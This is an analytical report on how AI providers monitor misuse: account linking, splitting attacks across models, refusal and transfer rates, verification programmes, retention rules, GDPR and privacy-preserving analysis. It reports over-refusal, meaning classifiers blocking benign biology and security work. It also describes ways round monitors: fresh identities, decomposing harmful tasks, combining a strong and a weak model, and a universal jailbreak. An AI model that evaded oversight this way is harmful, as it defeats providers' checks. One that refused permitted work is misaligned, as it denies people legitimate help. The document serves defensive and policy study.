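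Sun and colleagues prefer to count refusals among the controls, because adding unrelated traffic lowers the refusal rate without helping anyone who needs those pieces. This is the right way to judge the effect on a particular profession. But a provider might reasonably accept refusing a quarter of requests for a few capabilities if doing so prevented catastrophic harm. The same refusal rate would be much harder to justify for preventing ordinary fraud.

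All the tasks involve computer security, where a program can check whether an answer works. Questions about biology or chemistry may need more explanation of the user's circumstances, and an attacker may find those circumstances harder to imitate. Public data don't show how many legitimate users request each piece, how many are recognisable, or how often attackers combine answers from separate accounts. The percentages therefore can't predict what would happen on a real service.

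### Evidence from outside the requests

Sun and colleagues list several ways to get around their result. Each gives the provider more information or limits what an attacker can do with the answers.

Reliably linking accounts is the most direct option. If the provider can tell that four accounts belong to one person, it can keep a single record of that person's requests without mixing in those of strangers. The evidence might come from payments, an established reputation or a credential that proves something about a user without revealing their name. Identity checks reduce privacy and restrict access, and they can fail if an attacker borrows or buys someone else's identity.

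Making new identities expensive can also help when the provider can't link one user's identities. An attacker who uses a new identity for each of 20 pieces of a harmful task has to pay 20 times, while a legitimate user pays once. This works only if the price is high compared with what the attack is worth. A price that stops a small fraudster may not stop a government, and it may be too high for a student.

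The provider can also limit what happens to the answers. For example, it could run a program inside a closed system and return only the result, so the user never gets code to combine with other code. It could also restrict some capabilities to people who have permission for a particular job. These limits are useful for agents that carry out tasks, but they can't stop someone from remembering or copying an explanation.

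Isak and Dressman caught many more attacks by combining a user's sessions than by judging each one separately. This doesn't contradict the proof, because their system starts with the sessions already linked to one user.

Brown and colleagues had some success without such links, but few requests in their legitimate traffic closely resembled the attackers' requests. The proof concerns the harder case in which legitimate users want the same things as the attacker.

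Real attackers also make mistakes that the proof rules out. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets. The attackers used a separate program to divide the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, but Anthropic later uncovered the operation by combining evidence from different sessions. Such evidence can help a provider close accounts and investigate, even if it arrives too late to stop the first answers.

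The proof is therefore a reason to ask where a monitor's evidence comes from. Sun and colleagues say that researchers who claim a stateful monitor works should report whose requests it combines, why those requests belong together, and what happens when an attacker uses new identities. They also want tests to include matched controls, because without them a monitor that refuses everyone who asks for a certain capability can appear to catch attackers.

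### Tasks split between different providers' models

Even a company that links all of an attacker's requests to it can miss the attack, because the attacker can take part of the task elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who give the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model, which can do it without breaking any of its rules, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker one.

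In one experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote an ordinary, secure program. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, then changed it to add the flaw. The combination succeeded on 43% of 300 examples, while Claude alone never succeeded and Llama alone succeeded on about 3%, even when it did the work in the same two steps. The attacker therefore had to combine the models, not just split up the task.

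The gain varied with the choice of weaker model. With Llama 2 13B, a smaller version, the combination succeeded 4% of the time. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw, so the exact rates are uncertain, but its errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 3% and 43%. All of these models are now old, and an attacker with a current open model may need less help, or may be able to use help with harder tasks.

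The attacker sent Claude only one request for each program, so even a monitor with a perfect record of every customer would have had nothing to connect that request to. The provider could refuse only that request, and thousands of legitimate developers ask for similar programs, so D in the formula would be very large.

If the second model also belonged to a company with a monitor, that company might catch the harmful step. The two companies could also compare records, but they would first need a way to tell that the requests came from the same person. Neither option works when the second model is open, as it was in this experiment, because the attacker can run it on a private computer and no provider receives the request.

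## What OpenAI and Anthropic do after a flag

When a classifier flags a request, a company may be unable to tell from the request whether the user is an attacker, but it still has to decide how to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic may refuse the request, answer it only in general terms, pass it to a weaker model, have a person review it, or restrict or close the account. They also give fuller answers to some professionals who have verified their identity.

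### Refusals, pauses and partial answers

OpenAI set up its current kind of monitoring for biology in July 2025, when it released an agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks. *ChatGPT agent*, the agent's system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model), sorts biological requests into three groups. Help with weapons has hardly any legitimate use, so OpenAI trained the model to refuse it. High-risk dual-use help, such as practical advice on modifying a virus, can also serve vaccine research. The model may discuss these subjects in general terms but may not give instructions someone could follow. The third group is general scientific explanation, which carries little risk.

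A general answer of this kind comes from the model's training and needs no flag. A separate monitor then checks the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier picks out anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model sorts that content into a group and determines whether to block it. OpenAI used the same two steps for cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

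OpenAI introduced another measure with GPT-5.6 and kept it for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations and can pause an answer partway through. A second check then assesses whether the content is harmful, and the answer stops if it is and continues if it isn't. If the classifiers raise a false alarm and the second check correctly clears it, the user only has to wait briefly.

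Astra's safeguards catch more harmful biology requests than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, but they also refuse more benign ones. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested both models with BioTIER. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%.

If 1 biology request in 1,000 deserves a refusal, the new safeguards would correctly refuse about 170 more requests per million than the old ones and wrongly refuse about 37,000 more. The 37,000 figure is probably too high, because real users mostly ask easier questions than those in a refusal test, but benign requests would still make up most of the added refusals.

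### What OpenAI's accuracy figures count

OpenAI has published recall and precision for several of its monitors. The figures in the table are for individual prompts and responses, not conversations or accounts.

| Monitor | What it should flag | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, fast classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning model | Weapons and high-risk dual-use biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |
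| GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoning model, on prompts | Harmful actions and high-risk dual-use security work | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoning model, on responses | The same | 88.8% | 24.1% |

In the last row, about three in four flagged responses fell outside the restricted categories. OpenAI says it favours recall and accepts that the monitor will sometimes block low-risk work.

OpenAI tested the reasoning models on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high and low risk. Precision on live traffic could be higher, because ordinary requests are easier to classify, or lower, because harmful requests are much rarer.

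The figures aren't enough to calculate a false-positive rate either, because that also requires knowing what share of the test examples were harmful. If 10% of the prompts in the GPT-5.3-Codex test belonged in the restricted categories, the monitor wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. If only 1% did, it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the others.

Legitimate users can trigger correct flags, because OpenAI counts a flag as correct whenever the content is high-risk dual-use, whoever asked for it. A penetration tester, who attacks a client's systems with permission to look for weaknesses, could set off the monitor a hundred times, and every flag would count as correct. The share of flags that attackers trigger is therefore probably well below the published precision.

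The monitor also misses a lot. In 2,151 hours of testing, red-teamers found 132 confirmed cases in which the reasoning model failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

### Strikes and stricter settings

Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI concluded that serious cyberattacks are better judged as whole operations than as single actions, so it adds up each account's risk over time. Flagged sessions go to further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, to human reviewers. Depending on the findings, OpenAI may warn the user, withdraw the strongest security capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

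OpenAI bans users who try to create a biological threat and may tell the police in extreme cases. It also tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, which depends on being able to link those accounts to the same person.

A company that uses OpenAI's model in its own product may send requests from thousands of customers through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach a customer identifier to each request, so OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the others.

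An account's earlier requests also affect how Astra responds. If OpenAI considers an account higher risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use security requests it would normally allow. OpenAI's monitors also read more context for these users, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

An attacker who keeps changing accounts may never build up enough history to trigger the stricter setting, but a security teacher with a single account might. Astra would then refuse more of the teacher's ordinary work. If the company counted those refusals as further evidence of risk, they could keep the teacher on the stricter setting even though the original judgement was wrong.

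OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and says it expected the monitor to flag some valuable uses of GPT-5.3-Codex. It says this is why it opened a verification programme for security professionals on the day it released the model.

### Transfer to a weaker model

A company can also answer a flagged request with a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company sends high-risk security requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. Vaughan, a blogger who covers OpenAI's programming tools, writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) that the user gets a notice and that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to send all of the account's requests to the weaker model. This lasts until the restriction lifts or the user resolves the flags by verifying their identity.

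Anthropic does much the same with Claude Fable 5. It first sent flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8, but by August 2026 it was sending them to the newer Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The transfer may make little difference to users with simple questions. seconds0 ran an unofficial test of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions on Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. A student whose biology question went to Opus would probably have got an adequate answer, so the 36% false-positive rate did much less harm than it would have if each flag had led to a refusal.

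Transferring a request to a weaker model hurts users more when the task is hard enough to need the stronger one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Some of that gap may be chance, but Anthropic says transfers probably lowered Fable's scores. A biologist designing a new molecule may have no reason to use Fable if their requests are transferred.

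Transferring a flagged request to a weaker model protects against misuse only if that model can't do the dangerous part. An attacker who has split a task into easy questions may get equally good answers from Opus. A visible notice helps legitimate users, but attackers can also use it to work out which request to reword.

### Complaints and replies

Programmers complained soon after OpenAI began transferring requests. Vaughan points to dozens of reports that users filed about false flags in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and says that ordinary development work frequently triggers the classifier. Public reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

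In response to the general concern, OpenAI said it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and that it was refining its classifiers and notices. Even if that is true, it may not reassure someone whose job produces most of the flagged traffic. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had warned more directly that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

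pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers quickly objected when they learned that questions to Fable 5 about biology, chemistry and security might go to an older model. The restriction was particularly awkward because Anthropic had promoted Fable as a tool for drug discovery.

Anthropic defended the safeguards while accepting that they would frustrate legitimate users. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also argued that dangerous and useful research can look alike. Scientists making a live vaccine, for instance, have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

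Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which produced the 85% cut in biology transfers. The change mainly helps people with questions about health or schoolwork, not professional researchers.

Anthropic made a similar change for security with Fable 5.1 and says users of its programming tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 still transfers requests for penetration testing and for exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic also describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, but the figure doesn't measure how many legitimate users the classifier still flags.

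In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts only blocked uses that "the classifier is not intended to block" as false positives, so blocking an honest penetration tester doesn't count. Anthropic also says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable, knowing that the classifier will block some benign uses.

### The same 1% as a review, a weaker answer and a ban

How many false flags a company can accept depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose a service has a million legitimate users and wrongly flags 1% of them, or 10,000 people, each month. A review takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, a user who gets a weaker answer loses half an hour, and a user who is wrongly banned loses a 40-hour working week. Suppose the company also decides that false flags may waste a total of 1,000 hours a month.

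| Measure after each flag | Time lost per false flag | Total at a 1% rate | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent review | 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | 0.6% |
| Weaker answer | 30 minutes | 5,000 hours | 0.2% |
| Ban | 40 hours | 400,000 hours | 0.0025% |

The company could wrongly flag 6,000 users a month with silent reviews, but only 25 with automatic bans. The hours are invented, but any plausible figures would produce a large gap between the first row and the last.

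Reviewing each flag before a ban helps, but perhaps not enough. If reviewers made mistakes at the 5.3% rate that Cui and colleagues found among experts, 530 of the 10,000 wrongly flagged users would still lose their accounts each month, about 20 times the limit in the table.

The calculation of lost time leaves out privacy. In a silent review, a stranger may read someone's private conversation, and the user may never know. The calculation also leaves out the harm that each measure prevents. A company might reasonably accept more wrongful bans to stop a biological attack than to stop small frauds. But a ban may do less to stop a determined attacker than it seems to, because the attacker can keep a spare account ready, while an honest professional is less likely to have one.

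### Access for verified professionals

Both companies let some professionals bypass the ordinary limits if they provide evidence other than their requests. OpenAI opened its programme for security work in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). At first, anyone who logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced security capabilities, but people who often used the high-risk ones then had to verify their identity to keep access to them.

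*GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three levels of verified access as of May, shown in the first three rows below. The fourth row comes from OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and the last two are programmes that Anthropic describes.

| Programme | Who can use it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual security access | Defenders who verify their identity | Fewer refusals of defensive work by GPT-5.5 |
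| OpenAI, enterprise security access | Organisations that apply through an OpenAI representative | The same for a whole team |
| OpenAI, security researchers | Researchers whom OpenAI invites | GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time |
| OpenAI, life sciences | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use biology |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Vetted applicants who do defensive security work | Some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer security restrictions |
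| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals | Mythos 5.1, with safeguards designed for professional research |

For life-science access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as what it plans to do. An identity document alone would not show whether an applicant has a safe laboratory or a good purpose.

According to OpenAI, Astra completed far more security tasks with verified access through Daybreak Blue, the company's later programme for defenders. On tasks that asked for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a vulnerability, its completion rate rose from 2.4% with normal safeguards to 92% with Daybreak Blue. On red-teaming tasks, it rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

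The model is the same, so nearly all of these increases must come from the looser safeguards. The increases also roughly show how much defensive work the normal safeguards block. OpenAI wouldn't count most of these blocks as false positives, because it intends to withhold exploits from unverified users, but honest defenders without access still lose the help.

A general model with looser limits may also be more useful than a specialised one. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them. On one standard test of exploit writing, Sol with Daybreak Blue access did best.

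OpenAI keeps monitoring users after verifying them and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks. In the earlier programme, verified users who often asked for help with harmful actions could receive a warning or lose access.

OpenAI has good reason to keep monitoring users after verifying them, since a verified user may be dishonest or have their account stolen. Its planning for Astra covers both stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope. Vaughan reports that from June 2026, individual members with access to the most capable security models had to turn on stronger account protection.

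### People who can't get verified

Verification favours people who are backed by an institution. OpenAI's life-science programme excludes independent biologists who have no service agreement. Freelance security researchers can verify their identity but still need an invitation to use the most permissive model. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations at release. That excluded researchers elsewhere who may have an equally good reason to use it, or perhaps a better one, such as a virologist studying Lassa fever at a public university in Ghana.

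Programmes that make AI cheaper for scientists don't necessarily solve this. The discounted plan in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* is open to people who lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution, and they can add other members of their lab. Any researcher may apply for free credits of up to $50,000 per project. But neither offer unlocks Fable for professional biology, so researchers get cheaper access to models they could already use.

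Verification can also make unverified users look more suspicious. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with exploits each month, and one of them is an attacker. If 900 of the legitimate users get verified, the remaining 100 people are the attacker and 99 legitimate users who couldn't or wouldn't apply. The attacker's share of unverified users has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The company now has a better reason to refuse the whole group, since doing so would turn away 99 legitimate users instead of 999. Those 99 are likely to include many of the students and independent researchers.

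The companies can reply that the realistic alternative is to refuse everyone, since giving these capabilities to all users would also give them to attackers. Unverified users can still use the ordinary models. OpenAI plans to expand its Daybreak programme in stages, and Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more US and foreign organisations to its programme.

This reply is fairly convincing for security work, where an individual can get some access with proof of identity alone. It is weaker for biology, where the companies mostly look for an institutional affiliation. That is reasonable for work with dangerous viruses, which requires a proper laboratory to be safe, but someone who analyses published genomes on a laptop may not need one. A supervisor or professional society could vouch for such people, much as a lab leader can already add students to Anthropic's discounted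 plan. The company could then unblock only the kinds of help their work requires.

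## What past requests a provider may keep and search

A professional who can't get verified may have only a history of ordinary work as evidence of honesty. A monitor can use that history only if the provider has kept it. Contracts, courts and data protection law all affect how long a provider keeps requests and what it may do with them. Deleting requests early protects users' privacy, but it can destroy the evidence that would clear an honest user, and it helps attackers who spread their queries over a long period.

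### What each kind of monitor has to store

Storage space is not the obstacle to keeping past requests. The table shows what different monitors would hold after 30 days for a service with a million users who each have ten exchanges a day, at 2,000 bytes of text per exchange.

| What the monitor uses | What the provider stores | Total size | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange or one conversation | Nothing after the conversation ends | None | Nothing |
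| Capabilities each user has obtained | 200 zeros and ones per user | 25 MB | Which sensitive capabilities each user has |
| Each user's most suspicious exchanges | The text of 30 exchanges per user | 60 GB | The exchanges that look worst for each user |
| Each user's whole history | All the text | 600 GB | Everything |
| Similar requests from all users | A searchable embedding of every request | 461 GB | Much of the text |

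Even the full text would fit on a laptop. The figure in the last row is for embeddings of 384 numbers, a common size for small encoders, stored at four bytes each.

A monitor that searches across sessions must also keep requests that look harmless. Liao and colleagues consider this storage realistic because developers are already building chatbots that remember earlier sessions.

### Recovering text from embeddings

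Deleting the text of past requests and keeping only their embeddings gives users little protection when the requests are short. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a program that recovers text from its embedding. The program guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the stored one. A trained model then uses the difference to improve the guess, and the program repeats these steps up to 50 times.

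With one widely used encoder, the program recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word. It also recovered many patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer texts were harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder and texts of up to 128 tokens, the program recovered only about 8% exactly, although many of its other guesses contained much of the original wording.

The attacker in these experiments could run the encoder on their own guesses. Users may still be at risk if someone steals only the index and doesn't know which encoder produced it. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one and extracted sensitive information from the translated embeddings.

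In Morris and colleagues' tests, adding a little random noise to each embedding made the original text much harder to recover and barely affected search. But they had trained their recovery program on embeddings without noise, and an attacker who expected noise could train one on noisy embeddings. A provider should therefore protect an index of embeddings about as carefully as the requests themselves.

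Summaries can also identify people without naming them. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as a woman in Georgia from her searches, which mentioned her town and people with her surname. The reporters had to combine several queries to identify her, but a summary could identify someone in one sentence, for example by describing a user as the owner of the only bakery in a named village.

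### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Both companies keep less data from business customers than from ordinary users of their apps. Some business customers also have a contract term called zero data retention, under which the provider, with stated exceptions, doesn't store requests or answers after responding.

| Account | Ordinary content | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Longer where security or the law requires it |
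| OpenAI API | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not stored | Not stored, with narrow exceptions |
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 |
| Claude API | Not stored by default, but 30 days for the most capable models | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 |
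| Claude API with zero data retention | Not stored | Text for up to 2 years |

An API is the connection through which a customer's own software uses a model. The periods in the table cover ordinary requests, but some features need to store data for longer. For example, OpenAI keeps objects from its conversations feature until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has zero data retention for other requests. Claude Enterprise, which companies use through Anthropic's own apps, lets the account's owner choose a retention period of at least 30 days.

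Training is a separate purpose from monitoring. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep de-identified copies of a consumer's chats for up to five years if the consumer lets it use them to improve Claude.

The two companies' zero-retention terms treat flagged text differently. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes a general exception to zero retention for chats and sessions that the company's automated safety systems flag. OpenAI always keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them. It can also withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse. After notifying the customer in writing, it may store the flagged content and have people read it.

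Under Anthropic's exception, a false flag also affects an honest user's privacy. In an earlier example, 39% of honest users with 1,000 exchanges had at least one false flag. If every such flag triggered the longer retention period, Anthropic would keep some of those users' text for up to two years.

The safety scores may outlast the text by five years. Once the text is gone, neither the user nor a reviewer can check it to see whether the scores were right. If Anthropic counted old scores when deciding how to respond to a new flag, an honest user could find those scores very hard to challenge.

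### Thirty days for the most capable models

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires that prompts and answers be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic was already storing their chats. By November, Anthropic had extended the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models, according to its *Covered Models*.

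Anthropic keeps past requests partly to detect attacks that send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. It also wants to detect espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests. By default, its staff can't read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some circumstances, such as after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

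A 30-day record should be long enough to catch an attacker who sends hundreds of variations in one afternoon. It would be less effective against the attacker in the earlier example, who collects one piece every 11 days.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative that lets a company keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that company's traffic and send any flags to the company's staff.

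Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention. This exception covered the companies with the strongest legal and commercial reasons for privacy, but not a freelancer with an ordinary Claude account.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. It also offers a version that keeps encrypted text on OpenAI's infrastructure, where its staff can't review the text unless the law requires them to. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which have never had zero data retention. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a mix of automated checks and human review.

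### What a monitor can do under zero data retention

When a customer has zero data retention, a provider can still check each request and answer while the model is processing them. Exchange classifiers and probes work as usual, and Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers for these customers. A monitor may also receive the whole current conversation, because the customer's software usually has to resend the earlier messages with each new one.

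Ordinary zero data retention doesn't allow a provider to search a user's earlier harmless requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that the company's existing checks under these terms assess each interaction separately.

Anthropic's retention exception for flagged text doesn't reliably preserve decomposition attacks, because their pieces tend to pass the classifier. Anthropic then deletes the evidence it would need later. A security teacher, whose requests often set off classifiers, could leave a much longer record than an attacker.

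Keeping only capabilities, recorded as a list of zeros and ones, might be a compromise. The list contains no prompts or answers, so a provider might argue that a ban on storing those doesn't cover it. But it still describes what a customer has done, and a customer who was promised zero retention might reasonably object.

The new systems keep more text but restrict who can read it. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full details. The customer can investigate and then decide whether to share any text with OpenAI to support an appeal.

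This works well when the customer also wants to catch the attacker. If someone steals a bank's login details, the bank's security team has good reason to act on a flag and can check which employee was supposed to be using the account. If the customer is the attacker, however, they learn from the flag that they have been detected. OpenAI can still act on the alert, but it can't read the evidence.

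Private storage also makes false-positive rates harder to measure. If only customers can read the flagged cases, the provider depends on them to label a sample. Dishonest customers would label their own flags as false positives, and even honest ones might not bother to report anything.

Attacks spread over several customers are even harder to detect. If each customer's text is encrypted with a different key, an automated system must be able to decrypt several customers' data to compare their requests. Customers then have to trust that the system reveals nothing else and that a software update won't change this. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on privacy-preserving monitoring, lists such trust questions among its challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, along with appeals, security incidents and updates.

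### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A provider can't guarantee that it will use stored requests only to detect misuse. *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that users' chats could contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers except those with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no request logs to preserve. A legal archive now held copies of conversations that users had deleted and expected to disappear within 30 days.

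OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and the company returned to its usual deletion periods. It still had to keep the logs already saved under the order. In a separate evidence dispute in the same litigation, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

Neither ruling concerned whether those users had misused ChatGPT. Divorce lawyers, employers or police could make similar demands for requests that a provider keeps for monitoring. Deleting requests promptly protects users from such demands, but only until a court orders the provider to stop deleting them.

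### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. Data in which a number replaces the name is still covered if someone could reasonably find out who it is about. Embeddings, summaries and capability lists linked to an account will therefore usually count as personal data for the provider.

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. If a provider keeps a user's earlier chats so that its chatbot can give better answers, it can't assume it may also search them for signs of crime. It should tell users about the monitoring when it collects the data, or show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

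Data minimisation means a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. Isak and Dressman's capability record caught slightly more attacks than a monitor that read selected messages, so a provider might struggle to justify keeping the messages for detection alone. But it could argue that reviewers need them to correct false flags, since the least intrusive record for detecting attackers may contain too little information to treat honest users fairly.

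The GDPR's storage limitation principle requires a company to delete or anonymise personal data when it no longer needs the data in identifiable form. The GDPR sets no general time limit, but a provider should be able to justify the period it chooses. Keeping safety scores for seven years would need a stronger justification than keeping data for 30 days.

The provider also needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is a poor fit because users must be free to refuse or withdraw it, and attackers would do so. The provider is more likely to rely on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse. It must then show that the monitoring is necessary and that users' interests don't outweigh its own. Preventing a biological attack would justify more intrusive monitoring than preventing spam. The false-positive rate also matters, because nearly everyone in the archive is innocent.

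To keep or search chats about health, religion or sexuality, a provider needs a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, because a legitimate interest alone isn't enough. This makes it difficult to justify storing every chat, since people discuss all of these subjects with chatbots.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene.

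Refusing one answer would rarely affect a user significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but closing an account that someone needs for work could. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered cases in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems detected possible fraud. The court found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

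A safety score can also fall under Article 22 before anyone closes an account. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, having a person review bans adds little protection if they always approve one when the classifier's score is high.

Similarly, a reviewer at OpenAI who receives only an alert's category and severity couldn't meaningfully check the decision unless the customer provided evidence on request. Article 22 protects people rather than companies, so this issue would arise mainly when the measure affects an employee or a freelancer.

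### Clio and the minimum size of a group

A provider can learn something about misuse without showing its staff individual chats. *Clio*, a December 2024 paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system for this. Claude extracts details such as the topic from each conversation and writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out identifying information. An algorithm then groups similar summaries using their embeddings, and Claude gives each group a title and description.

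Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations before an analyst can read about it, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. If the minimum were 50 accounts, an analyst could learn that 400 people had asked about building model submarines, but not that four people had asked about one unusual design.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed how common each topic was with 94% accuracy. This shows that Clio gives a good overall picture of what many conversations are about, which is a different task from judging one person's intentions.

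Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines, and removed them. The accounts used similar prompts, and no single conversation clearly broke the rules. For safety investigations, Anthropic lets a restricted set of staff trace a suspicious group of conversations back to individual accounts, so the privacy protections are weaker there than in its general research.

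Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's other classifiers. They had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own CVs, because the documents contained personal information. They had also wrongly flagged ordinary questions about network security and web scraping, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had missed some harmful content when users asked Claude to translate it.

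A provider can correct this kind of false flag without identifying anyone. If thousands of job seekers trigger the same classifier, the group is large enough for the provider to study and use to retrain the classifier. A few virologists who are falsely flagged might fall below the minimum group size, and the provider would not see the pattern.

Anthropic's *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025) describes a related system for monitoring agents that operate a computer. It summarises each interaction and then summarises those summaries, which can reveal a click farm whose individual clicks all look normal. The system can support decisions about particular accounts, but only if its records can be linked to them.

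A minimum group size doesn't guarantee privacy. If the minimum is 50 accounts and a group has 49, one more person makes the group appear, so anyone who knows about the other 49 learns that the last person joined. An attacker could create most of the accounts in a group. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that adds randomness to give a formal guarantee called differential privacy.

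### How differential privacy limits a flag

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the result of a calculation. A randomised system M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in only one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, changing one person's entire history can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

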